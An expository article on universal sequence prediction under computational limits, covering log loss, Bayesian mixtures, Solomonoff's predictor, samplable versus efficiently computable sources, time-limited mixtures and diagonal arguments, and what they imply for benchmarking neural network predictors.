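# Universal prediction with limited computation, and the benchmarks it offers for neural networks

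## What a universal predictor is and why computation has to be limited

Universal prediction, a field of information theory and machine learning, studies rules that forecast the next symbol of a sequence almost as well as the best rule in some large class, without knowing in advance which rule that is. In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff described the most ambitious version, a predictor guaranteed to predict almost as well as any rule a computer could follow. No computer can run Solomonoff's predictor, so much of the later work examines how much of the guarantee remains when the predictor has to finish within a time limit. This question also has practical importance, because a predictor with a proven guarantee would be a natural benchmark for neural networks that predict text.

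### Log loss and compression

In sequential prediction, symbols arrive one at a time, and before each one the predictor assigns a probability to every value the symbol might take. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain is doing this, with one symbol per day. The sequence is drawn from a probability distribution, called the source, which is usually unknown.

The standard score is log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, 1/4 gives 2 bits and 1/1024 gives 10 bits. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) gives several reasons for this choice. Because the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its symbols, losses on successive symbols add up, and the total loss of a predictor Q on a string x is −log₂ Q(x). A predictor also minimizes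 its expected loss by using the source's own probabilities, so overstating or understating confidence never helps on average.

Log loss also measures compression, through arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predictor's probabilities for the first symbol. It keeps the part for the symbol that occurred, divides that part in the same way for the second symbol, and so on. The final interval has width Q(x), and any number inside it identifies the string. The encoder outputs enough binary digits to specify such a number, and a decoder with the same predictor can repeat the steps to recover the string.

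Rounding to whole digits adds little to the code length. Every interval contains a smaller one that is at least a quarter as wide and that a finite string of binary digits identifies exactly, so rounding adds at most two bits. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) use this fact about intervals in a proof in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) accordingly bounds the average code length by the expected log loss plus 2 bits for the entire message, or 2/n bits per symbol for n symbols. Huffman coding, an older method that codes each symbol separately, can waste up to 1 bit on every symbol.

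The same link holds for language models, whose training minimizes average log loss. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) uses it to estimate compression rates from a model's loss, without building the encoder. If each symbol takes 8 bits in the raw file and the model's average loss is 2 bits per symbol, the file shrinks by a factor of four.

A predictor's loss means little without something to compare it with. If the data come from a probabilistic source, the predictor is compared with an informed predictor, which uses the source's own probabilities, and the expected extra log loss is called the redundancy. If no source is assumed, the predictor is compared with the member of a class of predictors that does best on the particular sequence, chosen in hindsight, and the extra loss is called the regret. Merhav and Feder point out that regret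 makes sense only for a restricted class. For any sequence, some rule predicts it exactly, and a predictor that hasn't seen the sequence in advance can't match a rule chosen afterwards.

### Mixtures and dominance

The main tool for building universal predictors is the mixture. It takes a list of predictors P₁, P₂, and so on, gives each a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and averages their probabilities:

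Q(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

When a new symbol arrives, each member's weight grows if that member gave the symbol more probability than the mixture did, and shrinks if it gave less. Hutter shows in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* that this update and the formula above describe the same predictor.

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term. This gives the property called dominance. Q dominates P with constant c if Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every string x, and a mixture dominates each of its members with that member's weight as the constant. Taking negative logarithms turns dominance into a bound on loss:

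−log₂ Q(x) ≤ −log₂ (c·P(x))
= −log₂ P(x) + log₂(1/c)

The extra loss totals at most log₂(1/c) bits on every string, regardless of its length or origin. Averaging over strings from a source P gives the same bound on the redundancy.

Suppose a mixture contains two predictors. The first predicts with certainty that every symbol will be 1, and has a prior weight of 1/1024. The second treats the symbols as flips of a fair coin, and has the remaining weight of 1023/1024. If the sequence consists entirely of 1s, the mixture's total loss after five symbols is 4.96 bits, and the first predictor's weight has risen to only 3%. After ten symbols the loss is 9.0 bits and the weight is 50%. After twenty the loss is 9.999 bits and the weight is 99.9%, and later symbols add almost no loss. The first predictor's own loss is always zero, so the mixture's excess loss approaches log₂(1024) = 10 bits and never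 exceeds it. Averaged over a million symbols, the excess is a hundred-thousandth of a bit per symbol.

The true source need not be on the list. Hutter shows that if some member is close enough to the source that its own redundancy stays below a constant, the mixture's redundancy grows by at most that constant.

Many tasks use another score. Hutter's example is someone who decides each morning whether to take an umbrella or sunglasses, with a loss of 1.0 for sunglasses in the rain and 0.1 for an umbrella in the sun. A bound on redundancy carries over to any loss function of this kind, as long as each loss lies between 0 and 1. Let L be the total expected loss of an informed decision-maker, who always takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the source's own probabilities. Let D be the redundancy, in natural-log units (1 bit is about 0.69 of them). Someone who acts on the mixture's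 probabilities instead has an expected extra loss of at most

2D + 2√(L·D).

With 10 bits of redundancy, D is 6.93. If the informed decision-maker's loss L is 1,000, the extra loss is at most about 180, or 18%, and if L is 100,000, it is at most about 1,680, or 1.7%. The extra loss grows at most roughly with the square root of L, so it shrinks toward zero as a fraction of L.

For a source with no randomness, a simpler argument gives a tighter bound. Whenever the mixture's top guess is wrong, it gave the correct symbol a probability of at most 1/2, so it lost at least 1 bit. With a budget of 10 bits, it can therefore make at most ten mistakes in total. The square-root term matters mainly for sources that are close to a fair coin flip. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) proves that if the probabilities of a binary source always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected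 number of extra mistakes is at most D/ε, however long the sequence.

### Solomonoff's predictor

Solomonoff's predictor, usually written M, includes every program in the mixture. M gives a string x the probability that a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, produces output beginning with x when its input is fair coin flips. Each k-bit program comes up with probability 2^−k, so short programs count for much more than long ones. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates this with a two-line Python program that prints zeros forever and a longer one that uses a counter to print ten zeros and then ones. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data, but the first is shorter, so M should favor another zero.

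For any source whose probabilities a program can compute, let K(source) be the length in bits of the shortest such program. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, states the central property, that M dominates the source with constant 2^−K(source), up to a fixed factor that depends on the machine. By the two-line argument above, M's extra log loss on any sequence is at most about K(source) bits. If the source has a 5,000-bit program, the extra loss is at most about 5,000 bits, whether the sequence has a million symbols or a trillion.

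However, M cannot be computed. Calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs will eventually print x, and some programs run for a very long time before they print anything. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a program will finish, a question known as the halting problem. Running all programs for longer and longer gives estimates of M(x) that rise towards its true value, but there is no general way to tell how close an estimate is.

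No computable predictor can keep its loss within a constant of every other computable predictor's loss. For any computable predictor of binary sequences, we can write a program that runs it at every step and outputs the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least 1 bit per symbol, while another computable predictor can run the same program and predict the sequence perfectly. M does stay within a constant of every computable predictor, so this argument is another proof that M is not computable. Hutter's theorem is slightly stronger, because it shows that even a predictor whose probabilities an algorithm could compute to any desired precision cannot dominate all computable sources.

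The program that generates the bad sequence, however, has to run the predictor at every step, so it is at least as slow as the predictor. The argument therefore does not rule out a predictor that competes only with rules faster than itself. The obvious fix is to limit computing time for both the sources and the predictor.

### Efficient computation and finite lengths

Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that on an input of size n it takes at most some fixed power of n steps, such as n or n². An algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps is not efficient. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) compares the gap between the two to the gap between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. The definition is convenient because it hardly depends on the details of the computer, and because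 an efficient program that calls another efficient program is still efficient.

The definition also has an obvious weakness, which Aaronson concedes. It classifies an algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps as inefficient and one that takes n^10000 steps as efficient. Yet for an input of size one million, the first needs about one step and the second needs 10^60000. The second becomes faster only when n passes about 30 trillion. Such extreme cases are rare in practice, and Aaronson defends the definition on the grounds that it has matched practical experience well.

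Loss bounds have the same weakness. An asymptotic guarantee applies as the sequence grows without limit, but people compare predictors on finite sequences. A bound that allows a million extra bits allows a negligible amount per symbol over ten billion binary symbols. Over a hundred thousand symbols it allows 10 bits per symbol, while guessing 50–50 every time loses only 1. Solomonoff's predictor has this problem because K(source) depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth notes that on a strange enough machine, the program with the counter is the shorter of the two. Changing machines shifts the bound only by a constant, but Leike observes that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-length guarantee that holds for all machines.

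Time limits create a further difficulty, known from cryptography. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. A polynomial-time program can compute it, but no polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces a given output. Multiplication is the standard example. The schoolbook method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, but the fastest known way to factor an n-digit number on an ordinary computer takes roughly 2^(n^(1/3)) steps, according to Aaronson.

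No one has proved that one-way functions exist. In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) call whether they exist the most important open problem in cryptography, because private-key encryption and digital signatures are possible if and only if they do. One candidate relies on the difficulty of factoring, and a large quantum computer would break it. Others rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One-way functions matter for prediction because running a source forwards may be far easier than working out its hidden starting point from its output. Pseudorandom generators use this asymmetry to stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one.

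### Three demands on a benchmark

A benchmark predictor for neural networks has to meet three demands:

- It covers a broad class of sources, since text, code and audio contain many kinds of regularity.
- It has a proven guarantee for that class, preferably with constants that mean something at the lengths people actually test.
- Someone can run it, so that it yields a number to set beside the network's loss.

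Kosoy (2026), in *Stringological sequence prediction I*, lists nearly the same demands for predictors of deterministic sequences and finds few algorithms that meet them all. Solomonoff's predictor meets the first two but not the third. Context-tree weighting, an efficient mixture over models that predict each symbol from a limited number of preceding ones, has strong guarantees for some random sources, but among deterministic sequences these models often cover only the periodic ones. Neural networks can be run in practice and predict many kinds of data extremely well, but Kosoy finds few cases in which anyone can prove a strong bound on their mistakes.

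Solomonoff's predictor M does not supply the kind of benchmark needed here. Any program that prints a text gives an upper limit on M's loss for that text, up to the machine's constant, but no general method can determine how far below the limit the true loss lies. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) defends M as an ideal, the formal optimum for unlimited computing power, and cites preliminary evidence that leading AI systems roughly approximate it. Their account may well explain why these systems generalize.

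These demands conflict. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) describes the conflict between the first and the third: the class should be rich enough to include algorithmic patterns, but structured enough that a single computable predictor can compete with all its members. Adding sources to the class tends to slow the predictor or weaken its guarantee, and predictors fast enough for everyday use tend to have guarantees only for narrow classes.

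## Choosing the class of sources: computing probabilities or only sampling

Designing a benchmark predictor requires choosing which sources it should cover. When computing time is limited, the choice depends on what an efficient program can do with a source: print its one sequence, compute its probabilities, or only generate samples from it. These abilities define three classes of sources, each larger than the one before. Mixtures offer strong guarantees for sources whose probabilities can be computed efficiently, but those guarantees may fail for sources that an efficient program can only sample.

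### Three classes of source

A deterministic polynomial-time sequence is an infinite sequence for which some fixed program can print the first n symbols in time polynomial in n. Examples include any repeating pattern and the binary digits of √2. Such a sequence can be treated as a source that gives it probability 1 and every other sequence probability 0.

A source is efficiently computable if a polynomial-time program can calculate the probability of each next symbol from the symbols so far. The source itself can be random. Examples include biased coins and sources in which each symbol depends on the last few. Requiring exact fractions would needlessly exclude some sources, such as a coin that lands heads with probability 1/√2. Filan and colleagues therefore use a weaker condition, calling a source estimable in polynomial time if a polynomial-time program can calculate, for every string,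 a number within a constant factor of the string's true probability. The coin meets this condition because the program can use more digits of 1/√2 as the string gets longer.

Estimating probabilities to within a constant factor is enough for prediction, provided that the estimates themselves form a valid predictor. Suppose the estimate for every string is at least a quarter of the true probability. By the dominance argument, the extra log loss is at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits in total, however long the string. The factor must apply to whole strings, because a predictor that gave each correct symbol half its true probability would lose an extra bit at every step.

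A source is samplable if a polynomial-time program can turn fair coin flips into strings with the right probabilities. The program does not have to compute those probabilities. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (Nandakumar, Pulari and colleagues, 2024) extends this definition from strings of a given length to infinite sequences. A single program must generate strings of every length, and the probability of each string must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two one-bit extensions.

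Every deterministic polynomial-time sequence is efficiently computable, because the program that prints it also supplies the next symbol, which gets probability 1. Every efficiently computable source is samplable, apart from a small rounding problem, because a program can calculate the probabilities for the first symbol, draw that symbol with coin flips, and repeat this for each later symbol. Rounding is needed because no fixed number of coin flips gives an event a probability of exactly 1/3. Filan and colleagues avoid it by feeding random bits to an arithmetic decoder, which reads as many bits as it needs and prints each string with exactly the right probability. If the source is only estimable, this procedure samples from the estimate instead of the source.

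### A source that is easy to sample and hard to predict

A fair coin is efficiently computable but not deterministic, so those two classes differ. Proving that samplable sources differ from efficiently computable ones requires an assumption, usually that one-way functions exist. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives the example of a source that chooses a random string x and prints f(x) followed by x, where f is a one-way function. This source is easy to sample from.

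Suppose an efficient program could calculate the source's next-symbol probabilities. Anyone could then invert f on an output y by giving the program y as the past and repeatedly adding a next bit that has positive probability, until the string is complete. Only strings that f maps to y can follow y, so the completed string would be an inverse. This contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

The difficulty remains even if the predictor only has to approximate the probabilities. Suppose we draw the bits after f(x) at random, using the probabilities from any efficient predictor. If this produces a valid inverse with probability at most 2^−40, the predictor's expected extra log loss on the pair is at least 40 bits. For a one-way function, the chance of success shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n, so the extra loss eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n, though it may still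 be small per symbol.

If the program instead prints x before f(x), the source becomes efficiently computable, because each bit of x is a fair coin flip and x determines f(x). The order matters because, as Impagliazzo and Levin (1990) explain in *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances*, the coin flips that produce an output may contain more information than the output itself, so it is easier to generate a problem that is hard for someone else than one that is hard for oneself.

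There is a good case for taking samplable sources seriously, even if this example looks contrived. Levin's original theory of problems that are hard on typical inputs covered only inputs with efficiently computable distributions, which critics found too restrictive. Impagliazzo and Levin concede that samplable distributions can be strange, but call them "precisely the type which can be generated by realistic algorithms". Bogdanov and Trevisan (2006), in *Average-Case Complexity*, report the argument that any distribution found in nature should be samplable. This argument assumes that natural processes amount to efficient randomized computations, which is plausible but unproven.

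The choice of class turned out not to matter for Levin's theory. Impagliazzo and Levin proved that if some problem with efficiently checkable solutions is hard on samplable inputs, another such problem is hard on uniformly random inputs. But the choice does matter for prediction, because if one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can predict all samplable sources, a task they call universal extrapolation.

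### Evaluators and generators

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) studies the same distinction for a learner who sees samples from an unknown source. The learner can try to produce an evaluator, which takes a string and returns its probability, or a generator, which takes random bits and returns a string.

In one example, the source flips a set of hidden fair coins, and each output bit is the OR of at most k of them, so it is 1 if at least one of those coins shows 1. Generating an output is easy, but when k is at least 3, calculating the probability of a given output can be extremely hard because the calculation can encode a counting problem.

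Suppose we want to count the settings of the variables that satisfy a formula such as "(a or b) and (b or c)". We can use a circuit with a hidden coin for each variable and another, acting as a switch, for each possible pair of variables. For each pair, the circuit outputs the switch and the OR of the switch and the two variables. We ask for the probability that the switches are 0 for the pairs in the formula and 1 for all other pairs, and that every OR is 1. A pair whose switch is 0 needs at least one of its variables to be 1, while the other pairs can have any values. The example has three variables and three possible pairs, so the switches take the required values with probability 1/8. Five of the eight settings of the variables satisfy the formula, so this output has probability 5/64. In general, anyone who can calculate such probabilities can count the satisfying settings. Finding one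 is easy, since setting every variable to 1 works, but counting them all is as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

A learner can nevertheless recover the circuit from samples, in polynomial time for any fixed k. An OR of j coins is 0 with probability 2^−j, so the learner can tell how many coins feed an output bit from how often that bit is 0. It can likewise tell how many coins feed a group of output bits from how often they are all 0. From these counts it can work out the overlaps and then the wiring. The recovered circuit is a perfect generator, but it gives no efficient way to calculate log loss. Replacing OR with parity, which is 1 when an odd number of the coins show 1, solves this problem. Each output bit is then either a fresh coin flip or determined by the earlier bits, so its probability is easy to calculate.

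An evaluator for complete strings is not always enough for prediction either. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) considers strings made up of a logical formula followed by values of its variables that make it true. The weight of each valid string depends only on its length, so it is easy to calculate. But predicting the first bit after the formula requires determining whether any solution begins with that bit, which is NP-hard. Naor's *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation* constructs a class for which learning an evaluator is feasible but finding a generator is not. Efficient computability here therefore refers to next-symbol probabilities.

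Standard language models are autoregressive, meaning that they predict each symbol from the preceding ones. Assuming that polynomial-size circuits cannot solve every NP problem, Lin and colleagues conclude that no autoregressive model can match the next-symbol probabilities of certain sources of this kind, even within a constant factor, unless its running time or number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length. This holds however much data the model is trained on and however long it is trained.

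The result concerns the hardest formulas, and in the basic construction the total probability of all strings of a given length falls exponentially with that length. A predictor that failed on every long formula might therefore add very little to its average log loss. The pair (f(x), x) is a more serious obstacle, because inverting a one-way function is hard on typical inputs.

### Where neural networks fit

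Complexity theorists usually call a distribution over n-bit strings efficiently computable if a polynomial-time program can calculate the cumulative probability of any string x, which is the total probability of all strings up to x in dictionary order. Fortnow proves that this is equivalent to having an efficient next-symbol predictor.

Strings with the same beginning sit next to each other in dictionary order, so the probability of that beginning is the difference between two cumulative values. The probability that the next bit is 1 is the probability of the beginning followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the beginning alone. Cumulative values can also be computed from next-bit probabilities, which multiply to give the probability of any beginning. A string that comes before x matches x up to a position where x has a 1 and the other string has a 0. The cumulative value of x is therefore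 the probability of x plus the probabilities of at most n other beginnings, each formed by cutting x off after one of its 1s and changing that 1 to a 0.

A neural network that predicts the next token in polynomial time defines an efficiently computable distribution. Fortnow treats the network's weights as advice, the term in complexity theory for extra information that a program receives for each input length. The advice can be hard to find, but its size must grow at most polynomially with the input length. Fortnow's example is a model with about a trillion weights and a context of about a million tokens, so the number of weights is roughly the square of the context length. Training takes months and prediction takes seconds or minutes, so it makes sense to treat the weights as fixed in advance.

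Current networks have only about a hundred layers, too few for an arbitrary polynomial-time calculation in one pass. Fortnow argues that models can make up for this by writing out their reasoning or by running code. But hidden reasoning makes probabilities harder to calculate because, as Lin and colleagues note, the probability of a visible symbol becomes a sum over all the hidden texts that might have preceded it. If the model can reason afresh from any given past, repeated sampling can estimate this probability. With 1,000 runs, the estimate for a symbol of probability 1/2 is usually within 3 percentage points. A symbol with a probability of one in a million would probably never appear in those runs, and estimating its probability as zero would give infinite log loss if it then occurred.

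Fortnow also argues that training data often come from samplable or even more complex sources, because events in the world result from long chains of complicated, unpredictable interactions. The argument is informal and not backed by measurements, but small examples are easy to imagine. A web page could print a large number followed by its two prime factors, which has the same form as (f(x), x). A network trained on such data has to treat some of the structure as random, and Fortnow proves that the best efficient fit to pseudorandom data is close to coin flipping.

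### One fixed program or a growing secret

Results on efficient prediction can seem to contradict each other because they concern two different settings. In the setting that Filan and colleagues use, one fixed source produces an endless sequence, so any secret in its program has a fixed length. Suppose the program encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a 128-bit key. The output looks random to anyone without the key. But a mixture over all 2^128 keys loses at most 128 bits more than a predictor that has the key. The mixture is about 3 × 10^38 times slower, yet this factor does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the mixture still counts as a polynomial-time predictor.

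In the other setting, each length has its own source, and the secret key grows with the length. Kearns and colleagues use a family of pseudorandom functions, with 2^n possible keys for inputs of n bits. The source prints a random input followed by the function's output. Anyone with the key can calculate every probability, but trying all the keys takes exponential time. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can learn either a good evaluator or a good generator from samples. Fortnow gives a similar example with a cipher. A network with the key stored in its weights can predict the source well, but an efficient training method that always found such weights would break the cipher.

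A fixed program can still have a growing secret if it is randomized. Nandakumar and colleagues study samplers that print n symbols using at most s·n coin flips, with s below 1. One such program could print pairs (f(x), x) with longer and longer x, using about one flip for every two symbols. The researchers show that if one-way functions exist, some sampler of this kind almost always produces sequences that short, fast programs can print but efficient predictors cannot predict as well as those programs' lengths would suggest. For some individual sequences, the gap can come close to one bit per symbol.

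### Which class to use

The best benchmark for a neural network's log loss comes from a fixed source whose probabilities can be efficiently computed or at least estimated. Next-token predictors belong to the same class, and mixtures can provide a guarantee. The encryption example shows why the constants need checking.

Deterministic sequences are better for testing whether a predictor can find an exact rule. They are a poor model of ordinary text, where one misprint would rule out an otherwise correct program.

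Questions about training need secrets that grow with the sequence length, because a fixed secret makes exhaustive search seem to take little computation. Samplable sources are the right choice for claims about what any efficient predictor could achieve on real-world data. On such sources, a large gap between a network and the informed predictor need not indicate a flaw in the network, because every efficient predictor may have a similar gap.

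## Mixing all programs under a fixed time limit, and what it costs

We can cover every source whose probabilities a program can calculate within a given time by applying that time limit to each program in Solomonoff's mixture. This removes the halting problem because we only need to know whether each program finishes in time. If the limit is a polynomial, the resulting predictor can run in polynomial time, but the number of programs makes it extremely slow. No choice of limit gives a single efficient predictor that covers all efficiently computable sources.

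### Building the predictor

First we choose a time limit t(n), such as n² or 1,000n³, for the number of steps a program may use to predict the nth symbol. We then list all programs in order of length, using a self-delimiting code, in which no program is the beginning of another. Such a code has at most 2^L programs of up to L bits. If we give each L-bit program a starting weight of 2^−L, the weights sum to at most 1. We give any remaining weight to a rule that always predicts 50–50.

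For a binary sequence, the predictor repeats four steps at every position:

1. Give each program the symbols so far and run it for t(n) steps.
2. Read its output as the probability that the next symbol is 1. If the program hasn't produced a number between 0 and 1 by the deadline, use 1/2 instead.
3. Average these probabilities, using the current weights, to get the prediction.
4. When the symbol arrives, multiply each program's weight by the probability it gave to that symbol, and rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.

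The default of 1/2 makes every program on the list a valid predictor, however badly written. A program that misses one deadline loses 1 bit on that symbol and can continue. *Feasible analysis, randomness, and base invariance* (Figueira and Nies, 2013) uses a harsher rule in a similar construction for betting strategies, where a program that misses a deadline permanently loses all its capital. The proof still works under that rule because it needs only the programs that always finish in time.

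Suppose an L-bit program has been running since the first symbol and meets every deadline. By the dominance argument, the mixture's total log loss exceeds the program's by at most L bits on any sequence. Each missed deadline adds at most 1 bit. If the program calculates the next-symbol probabilities of a random source, the mixture's redundancy for that source is at most L bits.

Equal weights give a similar bound. *Tight worst-case loss bounds for predicting with expert advice* (Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth, 1994) analyzes an algorithm by Vovk that combines N predictors, called experts. For many loss functions, the algorithm's total loss on any sequence exceeds the best expert's by at most c ln N, where c depends on the loss function. For log loss the bound is log₂ N bits, so an equally weighted mixture of 2^30 programs loses at most 30 bits more than the best of them.

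The running time depends mainly on how many programs are simulated. A universal machine needs somewhat more than T steps to simulate T steps of another program, and Figueira and Nies allow about T log T. Predicting the nth symbol with A programs therefore takes about A·t(n)·log t(n) steps.

A strict limit also excludes programs that are too slow by only a constant factor, which complexity theorists normally ignore. If t(n) = n², for example, a program that needs 50n² steps always exceeds the limit. Figueira and Nies solve this by multiplying the limit by a factor that grows slowly along the list of programs. Every program has longer equivalents, padded with useless instructions, and some of these are far enough down the list to get 50 times the basic limit. Their extra length gives them less weight, so the loss bound gets worse.

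### Running every program or admitting them gradually

The list is infinite, so the predictor can run only part of it at a time. One option is to fix a maximum length L and run every program up to that length from the start. The extra loss is then at most L bits, and the predictor runs up to 2^L programs per symbol. For L = 30, that is 1.07 billion programs. At a microsecond per program, a single processor would need 18 minutes per symbol, or 34 years for a million symbols. For L = 100, there are up to 1.3 × 10^30 programs, and one symbol would take about three million times the age of the universe.

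Like the mixture over all 128-bit encryption keys, this predictor still counts as efficient whenever t(n) is a polynomial.

The other option sets no maximum program length. The predictor starts with one program and adds the next one on the list after each symbol. The mixture assigns each program 50–50 predictions for all the symbols before it entered, so the predictor doesn't have to calculate them. The predictor runs n programs at position n, so each symbol takes about n·t(n) time, apart from the simulation overhead. Every program enters eventually, and the running time no longer contains a factor of 2^L.

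That factor reappears as a delay, since an L-bit program may have to wait for about 2^L symbols before it joins the mixture. If the earlier programs do no better than guessing, the mixture loses about 1 bit per symbol during the wait, even if the late program would have predicted every symbol perfectly. The total excess can reach about 2^L + L bits. For L = 30 this is 1.07 billion bits, or 134 megabytes, whereas the excess would have been 30 bits if every program had run from the start. Over a trillion symbols, the excess averages a thousandth of a bit per symbol, but by then the predictor runs a trillion programs at every step. For L = 100, the wait is about 10^30 symbols, so the guarantee is useless for any sequence that people could collect.

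Adding programs faster shortens the wait for longer ones but doesn't reduce the computation. If the predictor runs n² programs at symbol n, it includes all the 30-bit programs by symbol 32,768 and all the 100-bit ones by about symbol 10^15. But at symbol 32,768 it is already running about a billion programs. Any schedule that includes all programs of up to 30 bits must eventually run up to a billion of them per symbol.

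Actual losses may be far smaller than these worst cases, because a short program often predicts part of a pattern before the best program enters the mixture. But 30 bits is less than four characters of ordinary text, and a good model of English would need a much longer program. For a 5,000-bit program, 2^L is about 10^1505. The time-limited mixture covers a broad class of programs and has an explicit guarantee, but no one could run it as a benchmark for neural networks. Its one advantage over M is that, with a maximum program length, a large enough computer could calculate its exact loss on a given text.

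### Why no efficient predictor covers them all

A diagonal argument, like the one that shows M to be uncomputable, limits what any construction can achieve, including any that might avoid running the programs one by one. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind against universal methods of induction, and Sterkenburg opens a chapter on confirmation and computation with Putnam's argument. The version below also accounts for computing time.

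Let Q be any predictor that takes at most T(n) steps to predict the nth symbol. As before, we build a sequence by always choosing the symbol to which Q gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Q's total loss over the first n symbols is then at least n bits.

A rival predictor can run Q once on the past it receives, then give probability 1 to the symbol to which Q gives the lower probability, breaking ties by the same rule. The rival's program is Q's program plus a short instruction, and it needs only a few steps more than T(n). Its loss on this sequence is zero, so Q's excess loss over the rival grows by at least 1 bit with every symbol. Dominance would keep that excess below a constant. Therefore, a predictor that dominates every predictor with time limit t(n) can't itself run within that limit with a few steps to spare.

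Printing the sequence from scratch takes longer than predicting its next symbol, because each symbol depends on all the earlier ones. If T(n) never decreases, printing the first n symbols takes at most about n·T(n) steps. When Q runs in polynomial time, this total is also polynomial, so the sequence is a deterministic polynomial-time sequence. Every polynomial-time predictor therefore does no better than coin flipping on at least one such sequence.

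The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Suppose a predictor estimates the probability of a 1 as the number of 1s so far plus 1, divided by the number of symbols so far plus 2. The construction gives 010101…, because after each 0 the predictor gives a 1 the lower probability, and after each 1 there is a tie. The predictor's total log loss on the first ten symbols is 11.4 bits, compared with 10 for guessing 50–50. Adding a rule that recognizes alternation would improve the predictor, but the same construction would then produce another sequence that defeats the improved version.

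Any finite number of predictors can be combined without difficulty. For log loss, averaging two predictors adds at most 1 bit to the loss of the better one. In *Generalised Entropies and Asymptotic Complexities of Languages*, Kalnishkan, Vyugin and Vovk give a condition that covers many other loss functions. The loss must be efficiently computable, and the loss from an average of two predictions must never exceed the average of their losses. Any two polynomial-time predictors can then be combined into a single polynomial-time predictor whose long-run loss per symbol is at most ε above that of the better one, for any ε > 0 chosen in advance. An infinite list is a problem because no single polynomial bounds running times of n, n², n³ and so on. Speed priors, which fix no polynomial in advance, predict sources with any of these running times well, but Filan and colleagues prove that theirs can't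 be computed in polynomial time.

### Betting strategies and exact running times

Mathematicians have developed much of this theory in terms of betting. Ambos-Spies, Merkle and colleagues, in *Hausdorff Dimension in Exponential Time*, describe a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each symbol, stakes part of the current capital on 0 or 1. A correct guess doubles the stake, and a wrong guess loses it. Staking half the capital on 1 multiplies the capital by 1.5 if the symbol is 1 and by 0.5 if it is 0, which corresponds to predicting a 1 with probability 3/4. A gambler who follows predictor Q in this way has a capital of 2ⁿ·Q(x) after a string x of n symbols, so

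log₂(capital) = n − log loss.

A predictor that loses only 10 bits over 1,000 symbols thus turns one unit into 2^990.

*Resource-Bounded Measure* (Lutz, 2011) presents a theory of how large a set of sequences is within a complexity class. Ordinary probability, based on fair coin flips, can't measure this because there are only countably many programs, so every set of computable sequences has probability zero. In the polynomial-time version of Lutz's theory, a set has size zero only if a single polynomial-time betting strategy wins an unlimited amount on every sequence in it. The set of all polynomial-time sequences does not have size zero, because the diagonal argument shows that every polynomial-time strategy fails on at least one of them.

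The theory has the same limits as the time-limited mixture. As Ambos-Spies and colleagues explain, no polynomial-time strategy is universal for all polynomial-time strategies. But for each fixed k, some polynomial-time strategy is universal for those that run in time n^k.

They also report a result by Lutz about sequences whose nth symbol a program can compute in about n^k steps, for some fixed k. For any rate of capital growth below doubling at every symbol, some polynomial-time strategy reaches that rate on all of these sequences, so the log loss per symbol can be made as close to zero as we like. If k is not fixed, no polynomial-time strategy reaches any exponential growth rate on every such sequence, and the best worst-case guarantee is 1 bit per symbol, the same as coin flipping.

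Figueira and Nies consider all strategies whose capital on a whole string of n symbols can be calculated in about n^k steps. Calculating the capital of their mixture takes about n^(k+1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. To keep the exponent this low, they add programs far more slowly than one per symbol. In the binary case, program i enters at position 2^i, so only about log₂ n programs are running at position n. Program i has weight 2^(−2·2^i), which has to be tiny because the strategy's capital may already have doubled 2^i times before the program enters.

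This schedule would be useless for finite data. There are about a thousand programs of up to 10 bits, and the thousandth would enter after 2^1000 (about 10^301) symbols. But the delay doesn't affect the proof, which depends only on whether a strategy's winnings stay bounded over an infinite sequence.

Figueira and Nies apply the diagonal argument to this mixture to construct a single sequence that limits the winnings of every n^k strategy. At each position, they choose the first symbol for which the mixture's capital doesn't rise. Since the mixture contains a fixed share of every n^k strategy, each strategy's capital stays bounded, and the corresponding predictor loses at least n bits, minus a constant, over the first n symbols. Calculating those symbols takes about n^(k+2)·log³ n steps, which is about n² times as many as the strategies take, ignoring logarithmic factors.

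For k = 3, the construction produces an absolutely normal number, meaning that in every base each block of digits occurs as often as it would in random digits. A program can calculate the number's first n digits in about n⁵·log³ n steps. But in the base used for the construction, a predictor limited to about n³ steps can save at most a constant number of bits compared with guessing the digits at random.

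### Limiting memory instead of time

A computer can reuse memory, unlike time. A predictor can run one program, add the result to a running total, clear the workspace and run the next. Running a billion programs this way takes about a billion times as long as running one, but needs little more memory than the program that uses the most.
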